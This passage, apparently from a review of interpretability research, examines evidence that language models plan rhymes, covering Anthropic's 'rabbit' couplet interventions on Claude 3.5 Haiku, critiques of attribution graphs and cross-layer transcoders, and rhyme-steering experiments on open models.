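The result for suppressing "rabbit" is the strongest of these, because the "rabbit" features were active in the unaltered run. The model wrote a different word without them, which is evidence that it normally relies on them. The researchers also measured the output, which matters because a drop in the features that promote saying "rabbit" would have proved little by itself.

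Changing the rhyme sound is weaker evidence for a plan. It supports the first step of the path, in which the sound at the end of the first line determines which endings are available. But a model without a plan could also use the sound represented at the line break to choose the last word when it gets there, so replacing that sound would change its ending too.

Damage to the record of the sound cannot explain why "green" appears when it is injected, because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it" and has no role in the original couplet. But the feature for "green" was not active in the original run, so the injection experiment shows only that the model can use a word placed at the line break. The suppression experiment is needed to show that the model was already using one.

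### Steering at one position at a time

To test whether the model chose its rhyme at "starving", the word just before it, Lindsey and colleagues steered the model at one token position at a time. At each position, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected the "green" feature, and measured the probability that the line would end in a different word. Steering affected this probability only at the line break, not at "starving".

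Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features at all the other positions unsurprisingly had no effect, because they are inactive there. The injection is more informative, because "green" can be added anywhere. Adding it had no effect at "it", one or two tokens before the line break, or at "starving", immediately before the word it was supposed to change.

The graph also has features at "starving" that promote saying "rabbit", and suppressing those should change the last word too, but this experiment used different features. Since the "green" feature normally responds to the word "green" in a text, adding it at "starving" may only make "starving" look a little like "green", which would not make the model more likely to write "green" next. The experiment therefore shows where this kind of word feature can act as a plan, but not every place where the model computes its choice of the last word.

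Lindsey and colleagues show these results for one poem. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, points out that they do not report how often the line break is the position where steering works across poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that they also don't report how strongly they steered. In another experiment in their paper, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym where the prompt asked for an antonym. To do this, they had to set the synonym features to six times their natural level, and the output began to change at about four times. If the poem needed similar strengths, the experiment would still show that the line break is special, but it would be weak evidence of how much the plan affects the output in a normal run.

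### Does the plan shape the words before the rhyme?

The evidence so far concerns only the last word. A model could have "rabbit" active at the line break, write the next six tokens without using it, and then retrieve it at the end. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, that would be forward planning without backward planning. To find out whether the planned rhyme also affects the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like".

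The same "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in this graph. They promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This connection makes sense because a comparison is an easy way to end a line about hunger with an animal. An account of the whole line needs links like this between graphs, since one set of activations at the line break contributes to two different words, three tokens apart.

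When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model no longer wrote a comparison. Maar and colleagues quote the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". "Habit" was the other candidate in the graph, so the graph was right about which word the model would use instead. The model also replaced "like a starving", which would make no sense before "habit", with "a powerful", which fits.

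This is the study's best evidence that the model plans, because neither improvisation nor a damaged record of the sound would explain why the model dropped "like".

Both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was". Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing a planned word changes the next token, later tokens and the planned word itself. The altered line seems to meet this requirement at "like", but it gives no evidence that the plan influenced "His", "hunger" or "was". These words suit either ending, and the model might have written them without a plan. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs for only two of the seven tokens, so they do not explain where "hunger" came from, or whether the model chose "starving" because of "rabbit" or "hunger".

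### Writing the whole line again

Next, Lindsey and colleagues repeated their earlier interventions at the line break but let the model write the entire second line anew. They drew 500 samples for each experiment and counted how often each last word appeared. With 500 samples, the standard error of a probability $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The estimates for this couplet are therefore fairly precise, though more samples of the same couplet cannot show what happens in other poems.

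The model restructured its line to suit the new ending. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote lines that end sensibly in "habit". Anthropic reports that with "green" injected, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

The researchers had originally expected a circuit in which the sound of "grab it" directly influenced the last word. If that path were strong, it should have opposed the injected "green" and favoured a word like "habit", but the line did not rhyme. Either the model has no such path or the injection was strong enough to overcome it. The model seems to rhyme mainly by choosing suitable candidates at the line break, and it does not reliably restore the rhyme later if somebody replaces them.

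The model used the injected word, "green", as the ending of the line. If the "green" feature had only made the model more likely to mention the colour, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line. Turner and colleagues' steering vector for weddings had that kind of effect, making GPT-2-XL bring up weddings but not at any particular point in a sentence.

### Twenty-five other poems

To check whether this works more widely, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They published four examples of successes:

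| Subject of the first line | Normal last word | Line with "rabbit" injected | Line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | "night" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
| Clouds and rain | "all" | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
| Boxes of books | "might" | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." |
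| A bot named Claude | "flawed" | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." | "who tried to be helpful and green." |

70% is a large effect even without a control group, because the model would hardly ever end a line about boxes of books with "rabbit" without the injection. If each poem received each word once, 70% means 35 successes out of 50. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%.

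One of the published successes, the line about rain, ends in "hare" rather than the injected word, "rabbit". This suggests that the "rabbit" feature stands for the animal more than for the exact word. It also makes it unclear how strictly Lindsey and colleagues counted successes. Accepting near-synonyms would be reasonable when testing whether the model works towards an idea, but it would give a higher figure than counting only exact matches.

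The 70% figure refers only to how the lines end, so it tests the first claim, that the plan fixes the last word, but not the second, that the plan shapes the words before it. The only evidence we have for the second claim is the examples, and some support it better than others. "Hop and bounce" clearly prepares for "rabbit", and a meadow fits with "green". But chatting has no obvious connection to rabbits, and "helpful and green" reads like an ordinary sentence about a chatbot with the wrong last word.

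Three of the four lines written with "rabbit" injected introduce the animal with "like a", the phrase that the "rabbit" features promoted in the original couplet. This fits the idea that the "rabbit" features promote comparisons in other poems too. However, four lines cannot establish this, because "like a" is common in verse and Lindsey and colleagues chose the examples from the successes.

### How often does the model plan its rhymes?

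The 25-poem test shows that researchers can usually make the model end a line with a word they choose, but not how often the model plans an ending of its own. Lindsey and colleagues address that only in a short note, where they report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives two possible explanations for the other half. The model may not always plan. It might improvise when a rhyme is easy, for example, and plan when few words fit. Or it may have planned words for which the cross-layer transcoder has no feature. The second explanation is plausible, since a plan that the transcoder failed to reconstruct would be hidden in the graph's error nodes.

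If the 25 poems resemble the others that Lindsey and colleagues investigated, injecting a word works more often than they can find one that the model put there itself. The model may have had plans that the transcoder missed, or the later positions may respond to any strong candidate at the line break, whether or not the model would normally have put one there. The injection results don't show which explanation is right. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could successfully edit facts in layers where there was little sign that the model stored them.

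The couplet is also one of a set of case studies that Lindsey and colleagues describe as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They present these cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. The couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but poor evidence of how often it does so or how it writes poems whose graphs nobody could interpret.

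### The objection that it is only one prompt

In a proposal on Manifund, a website where people raise money for research projects, Jim Maar and Denis Paperno objected that Anthropic provided "a single piece of evidence for this for a single prompt". In a later paper, Maar and colleagues put it more mildly, referring to a small number of persuasive examples from a single closed-source model.

The first version of the objection is too strong. Lindsey and colleagues ran several different experiments on the couplet, and the results could have contradicted one another. For instance, the graph might have shown "habit" as the other candidate while suppression produced an unrelated word, or steering might have worked at every position. The researchers also initially expected the opposite result, which makes it less likely that they read a plan into the graph because they wanted to see one.

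Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from one couplet, which rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". The 25 poems show that an injected word affects the end of the line in other poems too. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report suppressing the model's own planned words there, steering at other positions, or measuring how far the earlier words changed. The couplet therefore still provides most of the evidence that the model relies on its own plan, that the plan is at the line break and nowhere else, and that it leads to particular words such as "like".

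Maar and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reproduce the study, because the model is proprietary and the method is technically complex. Jacopin notes that the interpretability tools are also proprietary, and considers the result a single laboratory's finding until others reproduce it on independently trained models with their own tools. Neel Nanda, who lightly supervised Maar and Paperno's project early on, commented on Manifund that it is useful to check whether very simple techniques can reproduce what very elaborate ones have found. Researchers have since repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, while *Planning or Improvisation?* found no plan at the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights.

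## 2025 to 2026: does the traced circuit match the model's own computation?

The path that Lindsey and colleagues drew from "grab it" to "rabbit" could be wrong even if every experiment on the rabbit couplet is sound. They read the path from an attribution graph, which describes a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that gives the same output on one prompt. The substitute may reach "rabbit" by steps that Haiku does not perform. The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to one position rather than another, and a different set of steps might fit the same output equally well.

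### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has two halves, with separate weights. One half determines how much each position attends to every earlier position. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the residual stream at an earlier position $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Apart from a constant, the attention score is the dot product of the two:

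$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

An attention head has two halves, the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit produces scores, which softmax turns into the head's attention shares. The OV circuit, with the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, copies information in those proportions.

An attribution graph takes the shares from the original run as constants, so it covers only the copying. The graph for the couplet therefore could not explain what kept the model from writing "rabbit" until after "starving". This gap would matter even more in a poem whose third line rhymes with the first, because the model would have two earlier line endings to choose from, and the QK circuit alone could determine the choice.

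Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs essentially useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when World War II ended and picks option B, 1945, from a list of three years. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. They say they chose case studies in which attention was not central, so the published examples make the problem look smaller than it is.

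### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If feature $m$ has activation $a_m$ and direction $v_m$ at the current position, and feature $n$ has $a_n$ and $v_n$ at the earlier one, the score becomes

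$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m a_n\,(v_m^{T} W_{QK}\, v_n) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Each term in the sum comes from one pair of features, so a researcher can sort the terms by size and see which pairs raised the score.

They also needed to know which heads mattered for each edge of a graph. If two features are many layers apart, information can pass between them through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, they replaced the transcoders in these graphs with an autoencoder trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses one layer and involves at most one head at a time. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may describe only the exact prompt they came from.

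One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The old graph could only trace this "Sally" back to the earlier one. The new method found features at the earlier "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, and these features raised the scores of the heads that copied the name. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the features only where those heads computed their scores, leaving what the heads would copy unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead.

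The intervention involved roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise take over, as the backup head does in GPT-2 Small.

Kamath and colleagues expected that Haiku, when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, would first recall the color of bananas and then compare it with yellow. They found no clear sign of this. Instead, one set of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and a different set did so when they didn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Much the same information about the banana went into both answers, but different heads carried it, so a graph with frozen attention would have missed almost everything of interest.

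For the question about the war, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. The method also doesn't fully explain the attention shares, because each position's share also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Researchers still have to inspect a head manually to find out why it did not attend to another position.

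The published examples cover names, antonyms, multiple-choice answers and true or false statements, but not rhymes. For the couplet, the obvious experiment would be to list the pairs behind the attention from "starving" to the line break, then suppress the strongest of them only in the attention scores. If "rabbit" then disappeared, that would help explain why the model retrieves the word when it does.

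*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

### How Haiku decides that a line is full

The most detailed account of attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku is about line breaks, though in prose. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. A model continuing such a text has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but it receives tokens without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Haiku had adapted to every width by the third line.

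In their main example, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the current one has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Haiku correctly predicts a line break. The graph suggested these steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the number of characters in the current line from the tokens since the last line break.
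2. Activations at the earlier line breaks represent the width of the lines before them.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters are left.
4. Late layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

The third step is a good example of a QK circuit that people can understand. Haiku doesn't store the character count as one number that gets larger. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. To see why a curve helps, suppose that it were part of a circle, with the count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and the line width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$. If $W_{QK}$ turns one of them by $\omega \varepsilon$, the score is proportional to

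$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The dot product is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters are left. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would be a multiple of $k \times i$, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn it in this way. The heads come in sets with different offsets, because a single head can give nearly the same output for 5 and for 17 remaining characters.

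Gurnee and colleagues tested the account in Haiku itself. Removing the six dimensions substantially harmed its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line. They also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks a position in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prose example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which normally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only moderate effects. They probably would not have thought of this test if their idea of how the model counts were badly wrong.

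This study is probably the best argument for using graphs. The team first used only probes and patching and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The graph showed them what to look for. But it also split the character count into ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and the team had to find the underlying curve by hand. They call this a "complexity tax", meaning that a description in features can be true but much more complicated than necessary.

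Haiku's fourth step combines a likely word with an estimate of the room left in the line, and the account of the couplet includes no similar estimate. An estimate of the remaining syllables or beats could explain why the model doesn't write "rabbit" until after "starving". Gurnee and colleagues did not look at poems, and a line of verse doesn't end at a fixed number of characters. This explanation is a guess, but the same methods could be used to test it.

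### Disturbing both models in the same way

Even with attention included, the graph would still describe the local replacement model, which is built to match the original. To test whether the two models also share the same steps, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations at one token position in both an 18-layer model and its replacement, then recorded how the activations in every later layer differed from a run without the change. If the two models compute in the same way, the same change should lead to the same differences.

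They disturbed the models by changing a feature in an earlier layer, adding a random direction, or adding a direction to which one of the features is especially sensitive. They compared the resulting differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and normalised squared error, which is 0 for a perfect match. One layer after the disturbance, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the replacement's direction is roughly right but already noticeably off.

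The direction of the change matched less well with each layer, and its size could end up completely wrong. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the replacement model keeps the rescaling of the residual stream fixed, while the original model recomputes it. Transcoders trained separately for each layer gave broadly similar results.

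These results are compatible with the graphs' correct predictions about "Austin" and "rabbit", because those predictions concerned only the direction in which whole groups of features and the output would move. A graph could get that right and still be wrong about many individual connections. The test with identical disturbances is also harsher than it might seem, since some of its disturbances are unlike anything in a normal run. But a long path in a graph has to be right at every step, and the results give little reason to trust the details of a path across many layers unless someone has tested it in the original model.

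### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) keep graphs short when a model only repeats information, as with the seven Copenhagen features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that they can also shorten a computation whose steps are really different, and so make the graph wrong.

The demonstration uses a network small enough for the researchers to set every weight by hand. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and has to report whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

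$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If the two are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

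The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight features in the first layer produced all of the output, acting as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show no intermediate step between the inputs and the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did recover the second step, because the second layer's transcoder can use only that layer's input.

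The CLT learned the shortcut because the sparsity penalty is lower for one feature that writes to several layers than for several features. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the combined length in the penalty is $\sqrt{N}$, not $N$, and the tanh makes the penalty grow even more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant times the activation is 2. The penalty is then $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ for a feature that writes to one layer and $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99$ for one that writes to two. Writing to the second layer adds 0.03 to the penalty, while activating another feature there would add 0.96. The shortcut therefore has a lower total penalty as long as it doesn't need many more features in the first layer.

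A lookup table is easy to build for four inputs, but language has far too many possible inputs for a complete one. This might force a CLT to keep the model's real steps. The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, almost all of a CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers.

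The two kinds of transcoder also suggested different explanations for the same word. Gemma has memorised a common software license and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and the features had a similar effect on an invented license that Gemma could not have memorised. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation.

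Nobody knows Gemma's true steps, so the CLT might be right about the license. But the verb features affected the original model's output on this text and others, which makes it more likely that the CLT missed something. One proposed remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to several layers. The team had not yet trained a CLT that way.

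Developers of newer CLTs still mostly measure something other than whether the circuit matches the model's own computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets a CLT distribute a fixed number of active features across layers, evaluates its circuits by how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. The CLT in the toy example makes no errors, so it would score very well on such a measure.

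The token position where Haiku plans "rabbit" is more certain than the layer. A CLT feature at the line break can write only to MLP outputs at the line break, so the shortcut stays at one token position. But it could make a "rabbit" feature appear in an earlier layer than the one where Haiku computes the word, or leave out steps between the rhyme sound and the candidates. A CLT that skips steps is more likely to hide an intermediate stage than to invent one, and Lindsey and colleagues still found several stages.

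### Many explanations for one network

Even a graph without any of these faults might be only one of many that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this by brute force on networks with only a few neurons in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

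The researchers first found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that each compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then tried to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each circuit so that the operations agreed with the neurons' activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 different assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

Next they worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm for computing XOR and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They used a stricter test, in which they replaced the value of an intermediate step with its value on another input, both in the algorithm and in the network, and required the outputs to agree every time. For just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching the steps to neurons passed. Both algorithms had matches, so passing the test did not show which one the network used.

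As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number. This offers some hope for language models, which do many things with the same weights. But nobody knows how much the number falls in a language model, because enumerating all of its explanations is impossible.

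Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit a model. If an explanation only has to predict what the model will do and allow people to change it, several can be good enough. It is harder to settle when the model chose "rabbit" that way, because it can't have chosen the word both at the line break and at the last moment in the same run, even if each account fits the finished line.

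*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a smaller example to show why better experiments can help. Two units, A and B, both copy an input, and the output is on if either of them is on. The network still works with either unit switched off, so A alone and B alone each look like a complete explanation. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. But turning A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out B alone as the explanation. Turning B on likewise rules out A alone. The paper concludes that when a system has several routes that can each produce the output, researchers need a wider range of interventions to tell the explanations apart.

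The range of experiments on the couplet is therefore more useful than another graph would be. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the ending to "habit". If Haiku had a second route that could produce "rabbit" by itself, the ending should have stayed the same.

### The dead salmon

The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to look significant.

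A network with random weights is interpretability's equivalent of a dead salmon. It has learned nothing, so if a method finds a convincing explanation in such a network, its explanations of trained models deserve less trust. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute the right function.

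The proposed test applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. If that number is $r$, then

$$p = \frac{1+r}{B+1}$$

Twenty random versions are enough for a $p$ just below 0.05 if none matches the real result. In one demonstration, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT also did well, as Belinkov's warning would suggest, and the difference from the trained model was not statistically significant at any layer. Much of the information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random weights.

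The test is harder to apply to the rabbit study, because a random network writes no couplets whose endings one could change. A more useful control there would keep the trained model and inject a random direction of the same strength as "rabbit" or "green", to see how often a mere disturbance changes the rhyme. (Researchers have since run controls on rhyme steering in small open models.)

Several improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical controls, which weakens the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts a more reasonable exception for exploratory work. A graph used only to choose what to test next doesn't have to pass a significance test, as long as someone then does the testing.

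### What the rabbit result rests on

The doubts about graphs affect some of the conclusions about the couplet much more than others.

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Activity at the line break affects the last word | Interventions in Haiku |
| "Rabbit" at the line break also affects the words before the rhyme | Intervention in Haiku, which removed the comparison |
| Injecting "green" works at the line break and not at "starving" | Interventions in Haiku |
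| "Rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break in a normal run | CLT features read from Haiku's activations |
| The rhyme sound activates these candidates, which then act on features at "starving" | Graph, with partial support from interventions |
| "Rabbit" leads to "like" by way of comparison features | Graph for the route, intervention for the overall effect |

The first three would still hold even if every edge in the graph were wrong. They depend partly on the CLT, which supplied the directions that Lindsey and colleagues changed, and on the labels that people gave those directions. If the "rabbit" direction also represented something else, the effect would be real but its description would be slightly inaccurate. The results in other poems suggest that the label is roughly right.

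The fourth conclusion depends on the CLT but not on the graph's edges. The CLT computes a feature's activity directly from the original model's residual stream, so errors that build up in the replacement model do not affect it.

The last two are less certain. Suppressing "rabbit" made "like" disappear, as expected from the graph, but the effect could have taken a different route from the one in the graph. And when Haiku rewrote the whole line, it must have computed new attention shares for the new words, whereas the graph holds attention shares fixed. Those experiments therefore include whatever attention contributes to the plan, but they don't show what makes the model attend to the line break when the rhyme is due.

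## January to May 2026: rhyme experiments on open models

All the evidence about "rabbit" comes from a model that only Anthropic can inspect. Between January and May 2026, three groups published rhyme experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. Their measurements are fairly consistent, but their conclusions range from planning in every model to very little planning in any. All three studies depend on the sound at the end of the first line, which raises the question of how a model can represent sound.

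### How a model that only reads text represents sound

Each token reaches a language model only as an entry in a list, without its sound or spelling. Spelling would be an unreliable guide to rhyme anyway, since "laid" rhymes with "stayed" but not with "said". In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for information about sound in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights.

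The first experiment examined the token vectors, which the model looks up before its first layer. A linear probe turned each vector of 2,048 numbers into 44 scores, one for each common English phoneme (a unit of sound, such as the vowel in "grab"). It gave the right phonemes for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe trained on random vectors. So the model already has a good record of how a word sounds before its first layer runs.

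To find out whether the model uses this record, they asked it for words that rhyme with a given word and changed the vowel in that word's vector. Each row of the probe's matrix serves as a direction for one phoneme. If $\xi$ is the direction for the original vowel and $\mu$ the direction for a new one, the word's vector $E$ becomes

$$E + c\,(\mu - \xi)$$

For the word "leet", a larger $c$ moved the model's predictions from words with an "ee" sound to words with the vowel of "bed". But the directions do not separate the vowels perfectly. When used to change the vowel of "store" to that of "bed", they produced words with an "ee" sound at small values of $c$, though neither word has that sound.

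They then used activation patching to find the parts of the model that carry the sound to the position where the model outputs the rhyme. In one pair of prompts, the model had to rhyme with "clean" and "track", and its top answers were "keen" and "back". Patching a single attention head in layer 12 had an effect of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two runs. The next largest effect from a single component was 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

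This head attends from the end of the prompt to the word that needs a rhyme. Applying the logit lens to the head's output gives tokens that sound similar to that word, even in other scripts. For "plush" they include an Arabic token pronounced "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi one pronounced "een". The head must therefore copy something closer to sound than to spelling. McLaughlin and colleagues call it a phoneme mover head.

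In 100 runs checked by hand, the model had a correct rhyme among its ten most likely tokens 55 times, and in all 55 the head's output favoured similar sounds. In another 25 runs the head's output looked just as good but the model found no rhyme, so later steps can fail too. Two other heads attend in almost the same way. With all three ablated, the model no longer produced a rhyme as a single token. It instead assembled words from two tokens, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and these only sometimes rhymed. With any one of the three heads left intact, the model rhymed normally.

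A model that does this does not need to plan, because it must produce the rhyme immediately. In a couplet, however, several words come between the sound and the rhyme.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For nearly every size they included both the base model and the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. They steered with differences between averages instead of using transcoders because they wanted a method simple enough to use on every model.

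They grouped their first lines into ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ake". Each family had 85 lines for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. To move a model from one family to another, they averaged the residual stream over the lines of each family, at one layer and one token position, and took the difference:

$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{new} - \bar{x}_{original}), \qquad m = 1.5$$

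They added $s$ to the residual stream at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position that worked best. The model then wrote 50 versions of the second line for each of the 20 test lines.

In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct one. For example, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights normally follows "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two exceptions were base models that rhyme poorly even without steering.

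A new ending alone is weak evidence of planning, especially in these experiments. Steering at the last word of the first line usually worked in the lower layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents that word. Giving "wing" the sound of "light" in those layers is close to changing the word in the prompt.

To test whether the coming rhyme affects the words before it, Maar and colleagues deleted each couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model complete the remaining fragment. For example, a couplet rhyming "brick" with "trick" left "And stood for years, enduring every". If the rhyme had no effect on the earlier words, the model should complete this fragment with an "-ick" word no more often than it does fragments from other couplets. Every model completed fragments with a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been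 steered toward a new rhyme family, the models completed its fragment with a word from that family at a similar rate.

A shared topic could explain part of this. Many first lines ending in "-ight" are probably about night or light, so the second line would be too, and "light" would be a likely way to finish it even if the model hadn't planned the word. Topic is a less convincing explanation for steered lines, because they still follow a first line written for a different rhyme. A bigger limitation is that the test removes only one word. A line can pass just as easily if the model settled on "light" only after writing "in a golden" as if it built the line around "light" from the start.

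Experiments on how Gemma 2 9B carries out the change suggest that much of the influence does come late. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break and looked for places in the second line where its prediction changed sharply. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally predicts "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it predicts "sun and rain". Steering raised the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" from −2.6 to 5.48. Patching only the steered outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, into the unsteered model raised the difference to 4.61, so those two heads account for 89% of the change. In three other couplets they accounted for 59%, 66% and 93%.

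At every token of the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but what they copy makes a large difference only at certain positions, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then convert the sound into particular words.

### Where the sound is and how specific the plan is

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Steering at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku holds its plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Features from sparse autoencoders fit this pattern. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line that ends in one. It is inactive on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break after the first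 line.

Even the two Gemma models do not depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both the last word and the line break in Gemma 3 27B, the model could no longer do the task well. It still planned well with only one blocked, but its second lines led to their rhymes most reliably when neither was blocked.

These models also seem to represent the sound of the ending more than a particular word. In one experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards either "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering towards a whole rhyme family could. The researchers suspect that planning for a specific word emerges only in larger models.

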